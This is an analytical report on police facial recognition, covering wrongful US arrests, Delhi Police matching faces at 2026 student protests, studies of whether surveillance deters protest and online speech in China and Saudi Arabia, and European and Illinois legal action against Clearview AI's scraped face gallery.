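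The picture of the suspect came from the bank's security camera. According to the newsletter article *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), the software returned an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. If that is right, the gallery mixed police photographs with public profiles, as Clearview's does. At least one of the two candidates had to be wrong, so the detective should have known that he needed more evidence.

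In Fargo, North Dakota, a check of social media seems to have reinforced a facial recognition error. Police ran footage of a bank fraud suspect through facial recognition software, which matched it to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee. She spent more than three months in jail. Lipps says that a detective looked at her driving licence and social media "and agreed" with the match, and that nobody called her before getting a warrant. Because the software had picked her for her resemblance to the suspect, other photos of her were likely to resemble the suspect too.

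Some officers have allegedly left the weaknesses of a facial recognition match out of their warrant applications. Robert Dillon, from Fort Myers, was accused of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, at the opposite end of Florida. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer did not tell the judge that the image submitted for matching was of poor quality, or that a search of number-plate records indicated Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that time. In a Nevada case, the officer admitted in testimony in January 2026 that the arrest required corroboration and that there was none, according to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

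A murder case in Cleveland is harder to judge because the match may have been correct. Police used Clearview to identify Qeyeon Tolbert, then obtained a warrant to search his home, where they found evidence. They hid the face search from the judge who issued the warrant, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*. The trial judge threw out the evidence and compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. If Tolbert was the killer, the officers put a sound case at risk by hiding how they had found him.

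### Delhi, July 2026

In July 2026 students in Delhi protested over alleged examination irregularities and a leaked medical entrance paper, and demanded the education minister's resignation. Violence broke out around Jantar Mantar, the city's usual protest site. Delhi Police then used their Facial Recognition System and "other technical tools" to identify 2,873 men with criminal records who had been at protest sites between 20 and 25 July, according to Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* (2026), which attributes the figure to unnamed sources. At the time, investigators were still examining whether any of these men had taken part in the violence.

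In August the police told the Supreme Court that they had used the technology to identify people with serious criminal records, not for mass surveillance or indiscriminate profiling. This account comes from *Delhi Police tells SC only criminal records were matched* (2026) in Organiser, a weekly linked to the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which India's ruling party grew. Police have a reason to look for dangerous people in a crowd that has turned violent, and some of the men reportedly had murder or rape cases against them.

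The published figures do not fit the police's answer well. Only 989 of the 2,873 men had records involving serious offences. The other 1,884, about two-thirds, had records for lesser ones. The 989 include 101 men "booked" in murder cases and 284 in robbery cases, but police can book someone whom a court later acquits. The software also cannot find people with records without scanning the faces of people who have none, so the police would have had to scan law-abiding students even if they kept only the matches.

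Indian critics have objected to this use since well before 2026. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, argues that police acquired the software to trace missing children and then used it on protesters without a specific law authorising or limiting that use. In 2022 the group published a reply in which Delhi Police said they treated a similarity score of 80 percent as a positive match. That score does not mean the match has an 80 percent chance of being correct, and the July figures include neither the number of faces scanned nor the size of the gallery, so we cannot estimate how many of the 2,873 matches are false.

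It is unclear whether public posts contributed to the Delhi matches. The gallery held police records, but the probe images could have come from cameras, officers or posted videos. Separately, the authorities stepped up monitoring of social media and removed abusive posts about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. A student could therefore attract police attention by marching or by posting, and keeping a profile private would have helped only against the monitoring of posts.

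### What courts, legislatures and the press can do

An American wrongly identified can take the police to court with some hope of winning. In Russia, OVD-Info's clients had lost every lawsuit over preventive metro detentions that judges had decided by August 2023. US courts have also forced the disclosure of information, such as the Clearview report on Isaac Sant, which became public as an exhibit in his case. In India, the Supreme Court case at least led the police to give an explanation.

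Lawsuits over arrests involving facial recognition are still hard to win. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, partly because of a face match, and held her for 10 hours. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025), a judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds that an arrest requires. The robbery victim had also picked Woodruff's picture from a line-up, though a lookalike chosen by software may fool a witness as easily as a detective. Her case, along with another arrest, helped bring about changes to Detroit's rules on facial recognition.

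Much of what the public knows about ICE's tools comes from reporters. Legislators can use these findings to question the executive branch, but so far it has largely been able to ignore their questions. Democratic senators asked ICE in November 2025 to suspend facial recognition in American cities, but agents were using it in Minneapolis two months later. In November 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) accused DHS of a "repeated refusal to cooperate" with oversight requests and demanded that it preserve its records.

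Their party will control the House from January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas, but it is less certain that surveillance will be a priority. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin and Jayapal Demand Answers on Record ICE Detention Deaths* (2026) lists three areas for scrutiny: detention, the hiring and training of agents, and a contract for legal services to unaccompanied children. Facial recognition is not among them. Ramirez, who led the letter to the 12 companies, is seeking a subcommittee post from which she could pursue the matter.

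## Does this surveillance reduce protest and open speech?

Digital surveillance has probably helped Chinese police detain more critics, and there is moderately good evidence that police facial recognition reduces unrest there. The evidence on posting is mixed. Saudi critics who had been in prison posted less and in a milder tone, but their followers became more critical of the government. None of these studies measured the effect of police searching for a face from a public post, so the evidence on that practice is indirect.

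Surveillance could help a government punish more people, frighten people away from protests, or frighten them out of posting. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a person may delete their accounts but still march, or be too afraid to march but keep posting under a false name. Protests can also shrink for reasons other than fear, as when Moscow police detain known activists in the metro before a rally starts.

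### Why the effects are hard to measure

Police rarely disclose whom they searched for or how. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state AI systems, including Moscow's Sphere, and acknowledges that public data on covert systems leave "inherent information gaps". If researchers do not know whom police identified through posts, they cannot compare those people with the people police missed.

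Governments also combine surveillance methods. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how China has merged digital technology with grassroots organisations. Police there who arrest an organiser might have got the lead from a camera, a post or a neighbour.

The effect on protest is also hard to measure because governments buy more equipment where they expect trouble. Suppose a city with 20 protests a year buys face-search software and has 15 the next year, while a quiet city with two protests a year buys nothing. Comparing the two cities would suggest that the software causes protest, while comparing the first city with its own past would suggest that the software reduces it, even though the number might have fallen anyway.

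Self-censorship is even harder to measure. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023), in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, quote the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who says nobody can know for certain what people would have said without surveillance. If researchers rely on people's own accounts, anyone can claim to have been silenced, but firmer proof is often impossible to get.

### More political prisoners in China

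The best evidence that surveillance leads to more punishment comes from the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police programme that reached some areas earlier than others. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, used this staggered introduction to compare about 2,860 counties. In outline, the calculation is

effect = (change in counties with the system) − (change in counties without it)

The subtraction removes national trends and any lasting differences between counties. It gives the right answer only if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

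The programme's first phase was the one more closely connected with posts. It gave police population databases, identity checks at hotels, stations and internet cafés, and software that searched websites, forums and social media for keywords. Police could combine internet addresses with population records to identify who had posted something sensitive. About 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, had completed this phase by 2005. Spending on local police, prosecutors and courts then rose 11.6 percent more in their counties than elsewhere, or 3.6 percent more by a method that allows for earlier spending. These budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and only some counties had the internet tools by then, so the increase cannot be attributed to monitoring posts.

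The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu counted 4,531 detentions from 2006 to 2017 in a database of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 additional recorded prisoners per county per year. Xu describes this as almost a doubling because the average was 0.13, but it amounts to about 60 more recorded prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. The increase remained when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. It also remained when Xu excluded the 10.6 percent of arrests related to the internet, so this result mainly concerns cameras.

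The two groups of counties had followed almost the same trend before the last wave of cameras, and earlier political arrests did not predict which counties the authorities chose, which supports a causal reading. However, the database contains only cases that human rights groups heard about. If their reporting improved in the pilot counties just as the cameras arrived, better reporting would appear in the comparison as more repression.

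By 2017 the gap between the groups had closed. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. The data fit either explanation, but only the second would mean that people had changed their behaviour.

Xu also found that welfare spending grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first phase, which hurts even people who never protest. Xu's theory predicts this slowdown. A government that cannot tell determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied citizens has a reason to spend on welfare for everyone, but once it can identify the opponents, arresting them is cheaper.

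### Using the weather to test facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They matched police contracts in Chinese prefectures with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of events extracted from news reports. They first confirmed that unrest leads police to buy the software, mostly in the following three months, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading.

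The researchers use the weather to solve this problem. When protests break out elsewhere in China, one of two equally tense cities may have weather that makes unrest more likely, while the other does not. Nobody chose the weather, so the difference in unrest between the cities shows how strongly people respond to such a chance event. The researchers then test whether the response is weaker in cities whose police already own a lot of facial recognition software. If it is, the software may be the reason. A computer procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest, which left the researchers less room to pick convenient ones.

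The core of their equation is

$$\text{unrest} = \beta_2 W + \beta_3\,(W \times A) + \text{other terms}$$

W is how favourable the weather was to unrest, and A is the amount of facial recognition software the police had bought by the previous quarter. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies. The estimate of β<sub>2</sub> is 0.92, and the estimate of β<sub>3</sub> is −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of software, one unit of favourable weather goes with 0.92 units more unrest. In a prefecture with one unit more software, the same weather goes with 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 units more unrest, which is a quarter less.

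The table repeats this calculation for other things that might explain the result.

| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of favourable weather at the average level | Effect at one unit above average |
|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 0.94 | 0.89 |
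| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. These results make it less likely that places with facial recognition are calmer only because their governments like new technology, or because earlier unrest had already died down. High-resolution cameras without the software did not reduce unrest either.

The method still isolates only part of the cause. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of software, unlike the weather, is not random. Police forces that buy a lot of it may also recruit more informers or put more pressure on local organisers, and either could keep people at home in any weather. The result held when the researchers allowed for police hiring, but hiring figures do not include informers. The weather strongly predicted unrest mainly in combination with unrest elsewhere in China, so the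 test partly compares how different cities respond to national waves of protest.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the published margin of error allows for a true reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott something. Censorship could also distort the count if police forces with more software were better at keeping incidents out of the news. The researchers reply that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, and that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest.

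The study is good evidence that some part of this police investment reduces unrest, but it does not show whether police arrested the likely participants or frightened them. It also examines police software and street cameras, not public posts. Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

### Posting after arrests in Saudi Arabia

The most detailed evidence on public posts concerns people who criticised the Saudi government on Twitter. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) identified 36 well-known Saudis whom the state had imprisoned, apparently over their online activity, and whose accounts were still active in January 2017. They collected more than 300 million tweets by these people, their followers and other prominent users.

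Prison did deter the 25 who had been released by then. They tweeted less in the month after release than in the month before arrest, and the same was true over a full year. To check that this was not ordinary variation, Pan and Siegel repeated the calculation with 10,000 randomly chosen dates. Arabic speakers rated the tone of the tweets from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive). The average for tweets about the regime rose from −0.7 before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year it became negative again, but less so than before arrest. Calls for collective action, already rare, almost disappeared.

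The arrests had the opposite effect on the prisoners' followers. In a sample of about 30,000 people who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to the prisoners, criticism of the ruling family and calls for a constitutional monarchy or democracy increased. Prominent critics whom the state had not imprisoned kept posting. Google searches for the prisoners' names also increased.

Pan and Siegel's choice of followers may exaggerate this backlash. Their sample included only people who had interacted with the prisoner at least once before the arrest and at least once after it. This excluded bold newcomers, but also anyone the arrest had frightened into breaking off contact. About 13 percent of all users who interacted with the prisoners did so only before the arrest. However, total interactions did not fall, even when the researchers left out the newcomers, so there was no general retreat.

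The Saudi results show how people respond to a publicised arrest, not to facial recognition or de-anonymisation. The prisoners were famous, so the police did not need software to find them. Pan and Siegel expect backlash mainly where an arrest does not change onlookers' estimate of their own risk. That may have applied here, because a follower could reasonably have thought the state was interested only in famous people.

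Punishments have since become much harsher. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* reports prison sentences of several decades for social media content, and one death sentence for online activity. The Atlantic Council's *Intentionally Vague* (2024) names Mohammed al-Ghamdi as the man sentenced to death and Salma al-Shehab as the person with the longest prison term for online speech. Such sentences could make followers more cautious than they were in 2017.

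### What people say about being watched

Interviews can reveal changes that a count of posts would miss. Murray and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including journalists, opposition members and human rights defenders. Interviewees overwhelmingly reported that fear of surveillance made people censor themselves and avoid anyone they thought the state was watching. They also said this fear damaged trust within groups, which made it harder to organise. The accounts from the two countries were very similar.

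All 44 participants had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it, so their answers cannot show how common these effects are in the general population. They were also still politically active, so the sample leaves out people who had given up altogether. Most had faced both physical and digital surveillance, and the researchers consider separating the two unworkable. Drawing partly on *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*, a companion study of Zimbabwe (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023), they add that people often adjust what they do instead of stopping. An activist might post as often as before but choose safer subjects.

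Newer surveys cover more people but mostly measure attitudes. In CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society* (2026), 56 percent of the civil society respondents were concerned about AI surveillance online and 50 percent about AI surveillance in public spaces. Some described self-censorship or reluctance to attend public events. But concern doesn't show that people spoke or protested less, and those who answer such a survey are likely to be among the more worried.

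In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two survey experiments in China with more than 2,000 respondents. They tested whether knowing that the state intends to use surveillance for control changes people's acceptance of four measures, from street cameras to more intrusive ones. This design can isolate the effect of the information, but accepting cameras in a survey is weak evidence of whether someone would protest in view of one. Respondents in China may also hesitate to criticise the state in a survey.

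Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance*, argue that pervasive monitoring makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk of disobeying. If the same is true of political activity, research done soon after a surveillance system is introduced will overstate its lasting effect. But the effect may weaken less for political activity, because the punishment for dissent is much worse than for breaking an everyday rule.

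### Backlash and adaptation

Some researchers doubt that surveillance can give governments reliable control. Besides provoking anger, it may lead people to hide their views, which leaves the state with worse information. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the Journal of Democracy, describes this as a basic weakness, because AI that learns from a frightened population learns from evasive and censored data. It adds that each wrongly flagged innocent person hurts the government politically. The argument about hidden views is stronger for text than for faces, because people can disguise an opinion with a joke or a code word but cannot change their face between protests.

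Protesters can cover their faces or interfere with the supply of pictures. According to Zalnieriute's *Power and Protest*, the Dallas police asked Twitter users in 2020 for videos of illegal activity at Black Lives Matter protests, and people reportedly sent them clips of Korean pop stars instead. Dmitry Ivanov's medical mask in Moscow and the protesters' private Signal group in Minnesota were less successful.

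Large movements have also carried on under surveillance. Zalnieriute writes that the Hong Kong police used facial recognition cameras to identify protesters in 2019. The demonstrations still went on for months. Iran had mass protests in January 2026, more than five years after a company linked to the state bought FindFace. In Chile, criticism of facial recognition during the unrest of 2019 and 2020 led the government to announce that it would suspend such cameras in public spaces.

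These cases show that mass protest is possible under surveillance, but not that surveillance has no effect. If fear of identification kept one in five people at home, a protest that would have drawn 100,000 people would still draw 80,000. Zalnieriute argues that facial recognition deters protest but does not measure by how much. Deterrence may matter more for small protests, where each participant is easier to single out.

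Publicity may explain why the Saudi and Chinese results differ. The Saudi arrests involved famous people and set off campaigns for their release. Xu expects governments to keep most repression out of sight because visible repression provokes anger and teaches people to hide their views. A quiet police visit after a face search is less likely to prompt such campaigns, so surveillance that helps police act discreetly could reduce protest without the backlash that followed the Saudi arrests.

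The best data are also several years old. The Saudi tweets end in January 2017, Xu's prisoner records in 2017, and the Chinese procurement contracts in 2019. Back then, tracing an obscure account usually took an investigator's time, so people with few followers had some protection. Language models can now attempt it for a few dollars. If ordinary users come to believe the state can find them as easily as it finds celebrities, they may be less willing to speak up after an arrest than Saudi Twitter users were a decade ago.

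## Can data-protection law stop the collection of faces?

European data-protection law very probably forbids companies from copying people's photographs from the web to build a face-search gallery. Regulators in at least eight countries have found that Clearview AI broke their laws this way, and most ordered it to delete pictures or embeddings. The company still has its gallery and reportedly has not paid its fines in the EU. Regulators and courts have had more success cutting off some of its customers. They can do less when police take a probe image from a post, because police usually compare it with official photographs that the state holds lawfully.

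### How the GDPR treats a scraped face

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018, and Britain kept a nearly identical version when it left. It covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including scraping photographs from public pages, and requires the company to have one of six legal bases. A scraper that never contacts anyone cannot rely on consent. The most plausible basis for a private company is "legitimate interests", which requires it to show that it needs the data for a genuine purpose and that people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. This balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, and few who uploaded photos expected a company in New York to index their faces for the police.

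The GDPR applies a stricter rule once software turns a face into an embedding to identify someone, because the embedding is biometric data, which is in the same protected group as data about health and religion. Nobody may process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies and they also have a legal basis.

According to the UK Upper Tribunal's judgment in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), Clearview's crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, copy each picture along with its web address and any accompanying text. If the picture comes from a social media profile, they also copy the profile's name, description and link. About 2 percent of the pictures in January 2022 included data on where they were taken. The crawlers do not bypass passwords, so they collect only what any visitor could see. By one estimate from 2022, the gallery grew by 75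 million images a day. At that rate, Clearview would replace a million deleted pictures in about 20 minutes. An order to delete pictures therefore achieves little unless the company also has to stop collecting them.

The ICO, the UK regulator, found that Clearview had breached many duties. The company lacked a legal basis and an exception for biometric data, had not told people that it held their pictures, and had not properly respected their rights to see, correct and erase them. It had also not assessed the risks beforehand. The duty to inform people is especially hard for a scraper to meet because it usually has no way to contact the people whose pictures it collects. People who don't know that a company holds their pictures also cannot ask it to delete them.

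### Whether a posted photograph is "manifestly made public"

One of the ten exceptions covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". A public profile picture seems to fit, but there are several difficulties.

The exception applies only if the person in the picture made it public, so it does not cover a photo of a marcher that a stranger took and posted. A scraped gallery contains many such pictures, and crawlers generally cannot tell whether the person who uploaded a picture is the person in it.

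In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that social media users manifestly make sensitive data public only if they have clearly chosen to make that data accessible to an unlimited number of people. Someone who never looked at a default setting may not have made that choice.

It is less clear whether a person who deliberately publishes a photograph also publishes the embedding that software can compute from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, says no in its guidelines on police facial recognition. This reading fits the text of the GDPR better, because the GDPR treats photographs and biometric data differently. One could still object that the embedding contains nothing that was not already in the picture, and that people who post their faces under their real names have published the link between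 face and name. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind the courts.

Even if Clearview won this argument, it would only have an exception to the ban on processing biometric data. It would still need a legal basis for each picture and have to inform people and respond to erasure requests.

### Separate rules for the police

When EU police investigate crimes, they follow the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 instead of the GDPR. The directive lets them process biometric data for identification only where strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also be authorised by law, protect someone's vital interests, or involve data that the person has manifestly made public. A search must therefore be strictly necessary even if it uses a public profile picture.

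The EDPB's guidelines conclude that a police search fails this test if it relies on a database built by indiscriminately scraping faces. Nearly everyone in such a database has no connection with any crime. The hardest case for this view is an abused child whom police can find only through a scraped database, because that individual search looks necessary. But the database can only help because it contains millions of other people's faces, and the EDPB objects to collecting them all. A court could still give more weight to the child's interests than the EDPB does.

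Regulators can enforce these rules more easily against police forces than against a foreign supplier. In February 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the national police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview. That year Clearview said it had never had a contract with any EU customer, according to IAPP's *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*. That could be true despite the Swedish case, since officers could try the software without their force buying it.

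The EDPB's objection to scraping does not apply when police compare a face from a posted video with their own mugshots. Police must still show that the search is strictly necessary and permitted by law, but the mugshot collection itself is lawful. For someone who appears in another person's protest video, the limits on when police may search therefore matter more than the rules on scraping.

### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

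The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with scraped galleries more directly. It forbids anyone to sell or use AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or surveillance camera footage. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, offenders have faced fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

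The ban has no exception for pictures that people published themselves, so it avoids the dispute over "manifestly made public". The word "untargeted" limits it, though. European Commission guidelines distinguish a tool that gathers as many faces as possible from one that looks for pictures of a particular person. The ban is also limited to creating or expanding a database, and does not cover searching an existing one.

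The ban may also not reach Clearview's main business. The AI Act applies to foreign suppliers if they put a system on the EU market or if its results are used in the EU. An American company that sells searches only to American police may fall outside it, even if its gallery contains millions of Europeans. The GDPR can apply to such a company because it covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The AI Act is better suited to stopping a European start-up from building a scraped gallery, or a foreign company from selling one to European police.

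All the fines against Clearview predate the ban, so none of them is based on it. An October 2025 criminal complaint against the company in Austria is also based on the GDPR.

### What regulators ordered and what Clearview did

Clearview is a good test of data-protection law because its business depends on scraping and several regulators have examined the same conduct. The table lists the main decisions against the company itself.

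| Country | Decision | Financial penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | February 2021: one federal and three provincial regulators find the collection unlawful. December 2021: the provinces order the company to stop and delete | None | Clearview challenged orders in court |
| Australia | October 2021: order to stop collecting and destroy images | None | A tribunal upheld much of the decision in 2023. The regulator ended its pursuit in August 2024 |
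| Italy | February 2022: ban and deletion order | €20 million | Unpaid |
| UK | May 2022: order to stop collecting and delete | £7.55 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022: ban and deletion order | €20 million | Unpaid |
| France | October 2022: order to stop and delete | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | Unpaid |
| Austria | May 2023: processing unlawful, with an order to delete one complainant's data | None | No known payment or wider deletion |
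| Netherlands | September 2024: order to end the violations | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for not complying | Unpaid |

Clearview's fixed EU fines add up to €95.7 million. The possible extra Dutch penalty would bring the total to about €100 million, the figure given by noyb, the Vienna-based privacy group that filed the Austrian criminal complaint. According to noyb, Clearview ignored the EU decisions rather than challenging them. CyberInsider reports that Clearview neither paid these fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data.

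These fines are hard to collect because Clearview is an American company without an EU office, and American courts do not normally enforce penalties imposed by foreign public authorities. The orders have not stopped Clearview from expanding its gallery, which has grown from more than 20 billion images in October 2022 to more than 70 billion now.

### Does Clearview "monitor" anyone?

Clearview appealed against only one of its European fines, the British one. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined it £7,552,800 and ordered it to stop collecting the publicly available data of UK residents and to delete what it had. Clearview had no British office and, by then, no British clients. British users had run 721 searches during a trial that ended in March 2020. By 2022 its clients were in countries including the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

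The UK GDPR can apply to a company based abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. So the tribunals had to decide whether finding faces counts as monitoring behaviour, and whether the law still applies when the company's clients work for foreign states.

The First-tier Tribunal, which heard the case first, used a rough grammatical test to identify descriptions of behaviour. Such a description contains a verb, because it tells us what someone is doing or where they are, while a name or a height does not. On this view, sorting faces by similarity reveals no behaviour, and merely identifying someone is not monitoring. But Clearview's clients monitor people when they use search results to learn about someone's work, friends or location, and the judges accepted that Clearview's processing was related to this monitoring.

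The ICO still lost in October 2023, when the First-tier Tribunal decided that the processing fell outside the regulation because Clearview's clients did law enforcement and national security work for foreign states. The company's general counsel said the ruling vindicated its "common-sense position", according to The Record's *UK ICO to appeal court decision Clearview AI*.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, taking a broader view of monitoring. It compared Clearview's gallery with footage from a hotel lobby camera. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever watches the footage, because it records them so that somebody can watch if necessary. Clearview similarly gathers pictures of people and arranges them by face so that a client can look someone up later. The judges held that this counts as monitoring even if nobody ever searches for a particular person.

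The judges also rejected Clearview's argument about foreign states, which was that its processing and its client's were "two sides of the same coin" when a search took place. They replied that the two parties do separate tasks, one after the other, and that Clearview has already collected and sorted the pictures before a client uploads a probe image. The company did not claim to be a state body or the agent of one, so it could not rely on a state's immunity.

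Clearview's case has some merit. The company argues that lawmakers wanted to regulate whoever does the watching, and that it does not know what clients do with their results. It also objects that a British order would change a tool that foreign police use to investigate crimes in their own countries. The Upper Tribunal's definition is broad enough that it could raise questions about search engines and web archives, which also collect information about people for later use. The judges narrowed it somewhat by referring to the later use of techniques that profile a person, a description that fits a face-search gallery much better than a general archive.

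The campaign group Privacy International, which joined the case in support of the ICO, argues in *Clearview and the long arm of the law* that under a broad exemption, neither the supplier nor the state might have to answer for a search. The supplier would be exempt because it serves a state, and the state would be exempt because it relies on a supplier. This is a serious objection because governments could then avoid data-protection law by buying a service instead of building one.

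The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, reports that the court has to interpret both the EU and UK versions of the regulation. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the questions as Privacy International described them to the court. Clearview would lose if it monitors people in the UK itself. If it does not, it would still lose if its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, unless work for foreign states is exempt.

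No judgment had appeared by early December 2026. Even if the ICO won, the fine would not be settled, because the Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had the power to act. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) explains that the First-tier Tribunal would still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was the right amount. That hearing would come more than four years after the original penalty.

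Clearview seems to fear the deletion order more than the fine. Burt reports that Clearview has argued such an order could end its business. The company may be exaggerating to persuade the judges, but its main product is a gallery of faces. The order covers only UK residents, so Clearview would have to work out which of its unnamed faces belong to them.

### A criminal complaint in Austria

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint that asked Austrian prosecutors to investigate Clearview and its managers. The GDPR allows EU countries to create criminal penalties for breaches, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. Managers can be held personally liable under this law and could be arrested if they travel to Europe.

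Section 63 carries up to a year in prison, but it is narrower than the GDPR. It covers people who misuse certain data for unlawful profit or to cause harm, and the person concerned must have a legitimate interest in keeping the data secret. Clearview could argue that nobody has such an interest in a photograph on a public page. Prosecutors could reply that the embedding was never public, which repeats the dispute over "manifestly made public", but they would have to establish this to the criminal standard of proof.

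### Illinois lets people sue

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but Illinois has had a Biometric Information Privacy Act since 2008. The Act requires a company to inform people and get their written consent before it collects a scan of their face. An ordinary photograph does not count as biometric information under the Act, so the requirement applies to the scan that software makes from the photograph.

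Anyone whose rights a company has violated can sue without waiting for a regulator. The law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so people do not have to prove how much money the scan cost them. The total can be large. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its face-scanning technology.

Clearview has made two settlements under the Illinois law, with quite different results. The first, with the American Civil Liberties Union in May 2022, permanently barred it from giving private companies and individuals access to its database except in compliance with that law. This restriction mattered because Clearview's early customers had included private companies. Clearview also had to stop serving Illinois police for five years and let the state's residents opt out. But it could still serve federal agencies and police in other states,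 so the settlement did little to limit the kind of government use that exposes protesters.

Clearview also blocked pictures with location data from Illinois, and decided not to compute embeddings from pictures on servers in the state or from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". A scraper can therefore exclude a place to some extent, but filtering pictures by where they come from is a poor way to exclude the people who live there. Only about 2 percent of Clearview's pictures had location data, and an Illinois resident's photograph may be on a server anywhere. The filter would also exclude a Canadian tourist's picture taken in Chicago if it still had its location data.

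The second settlement was supposed to compensate everyone in the United States whose face was in the gallery. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers agreed on a claim worth 23 percent of the company, to be paid if the company went public or changed hands. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. The company was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the claim worth about $51.75 million.

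Cash was a problem because the claims could far exceed Clearview's value. If the gallery contained one million Illinois residents, less than a tenth of the state's population, their claims at $1,000 each would come to $1 billion, more than four times what the company was worth. Some of the original plaintiffs wanted to go on suing even if this bankrupted Clearview. Bankruptcy might have closed the company, but most victims would have received little, and creditors might have tried to sell the gallery.

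The settlement also gave victims a financial interest in the business they were suing, because their payment would rise if Clearview sold more searches. It placed no new limit on what Clearview did with their faces. A group of states objected to these terms and said Clearview should at least let everyone in the nationwide group opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

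On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the approval of this settlement. Judge Hamilton (2026) wrote in *In re Clearview AI* that nobody had negotiated solely on behalf of the people who would get the least. Each Illinois resident would have received ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The court found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims through a stake in the company or leaving its practices unchanged, so a revised settlement could pay people more fairly and still let Clearview keep searching their faces.

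The unequal shares reflect the fact that protection depends heavily on where someone lives. Illinois residents had a law written for biometric data, while most other Americans in the case had only a general claim that Clearview had unfairly enriched itself. Hamilton called that claim speculative, partly because the company had collected pictures that were already on public websites. Making a post public therefore weakens a privacy claim far more in the United States than under the GDPR.

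### Where these laws do not reach

A company's location and assets largely determine whether a fine works. In November 2026 Italy fined Meta the equivalent of $880 million because its Facebook app for Android had accessed users' photographs without specific consent, according to AFP's *Italy fines Meta $880 mn over photo privacy* (2026). The case did not involve a face-search gallery, but Meta has offices, advertisers and income in Europe, so it cannot ignore a regulator as easily as Clearview has. A company scraping European faces could avoid much of this pressure by keeping its staff and money outside Europe.

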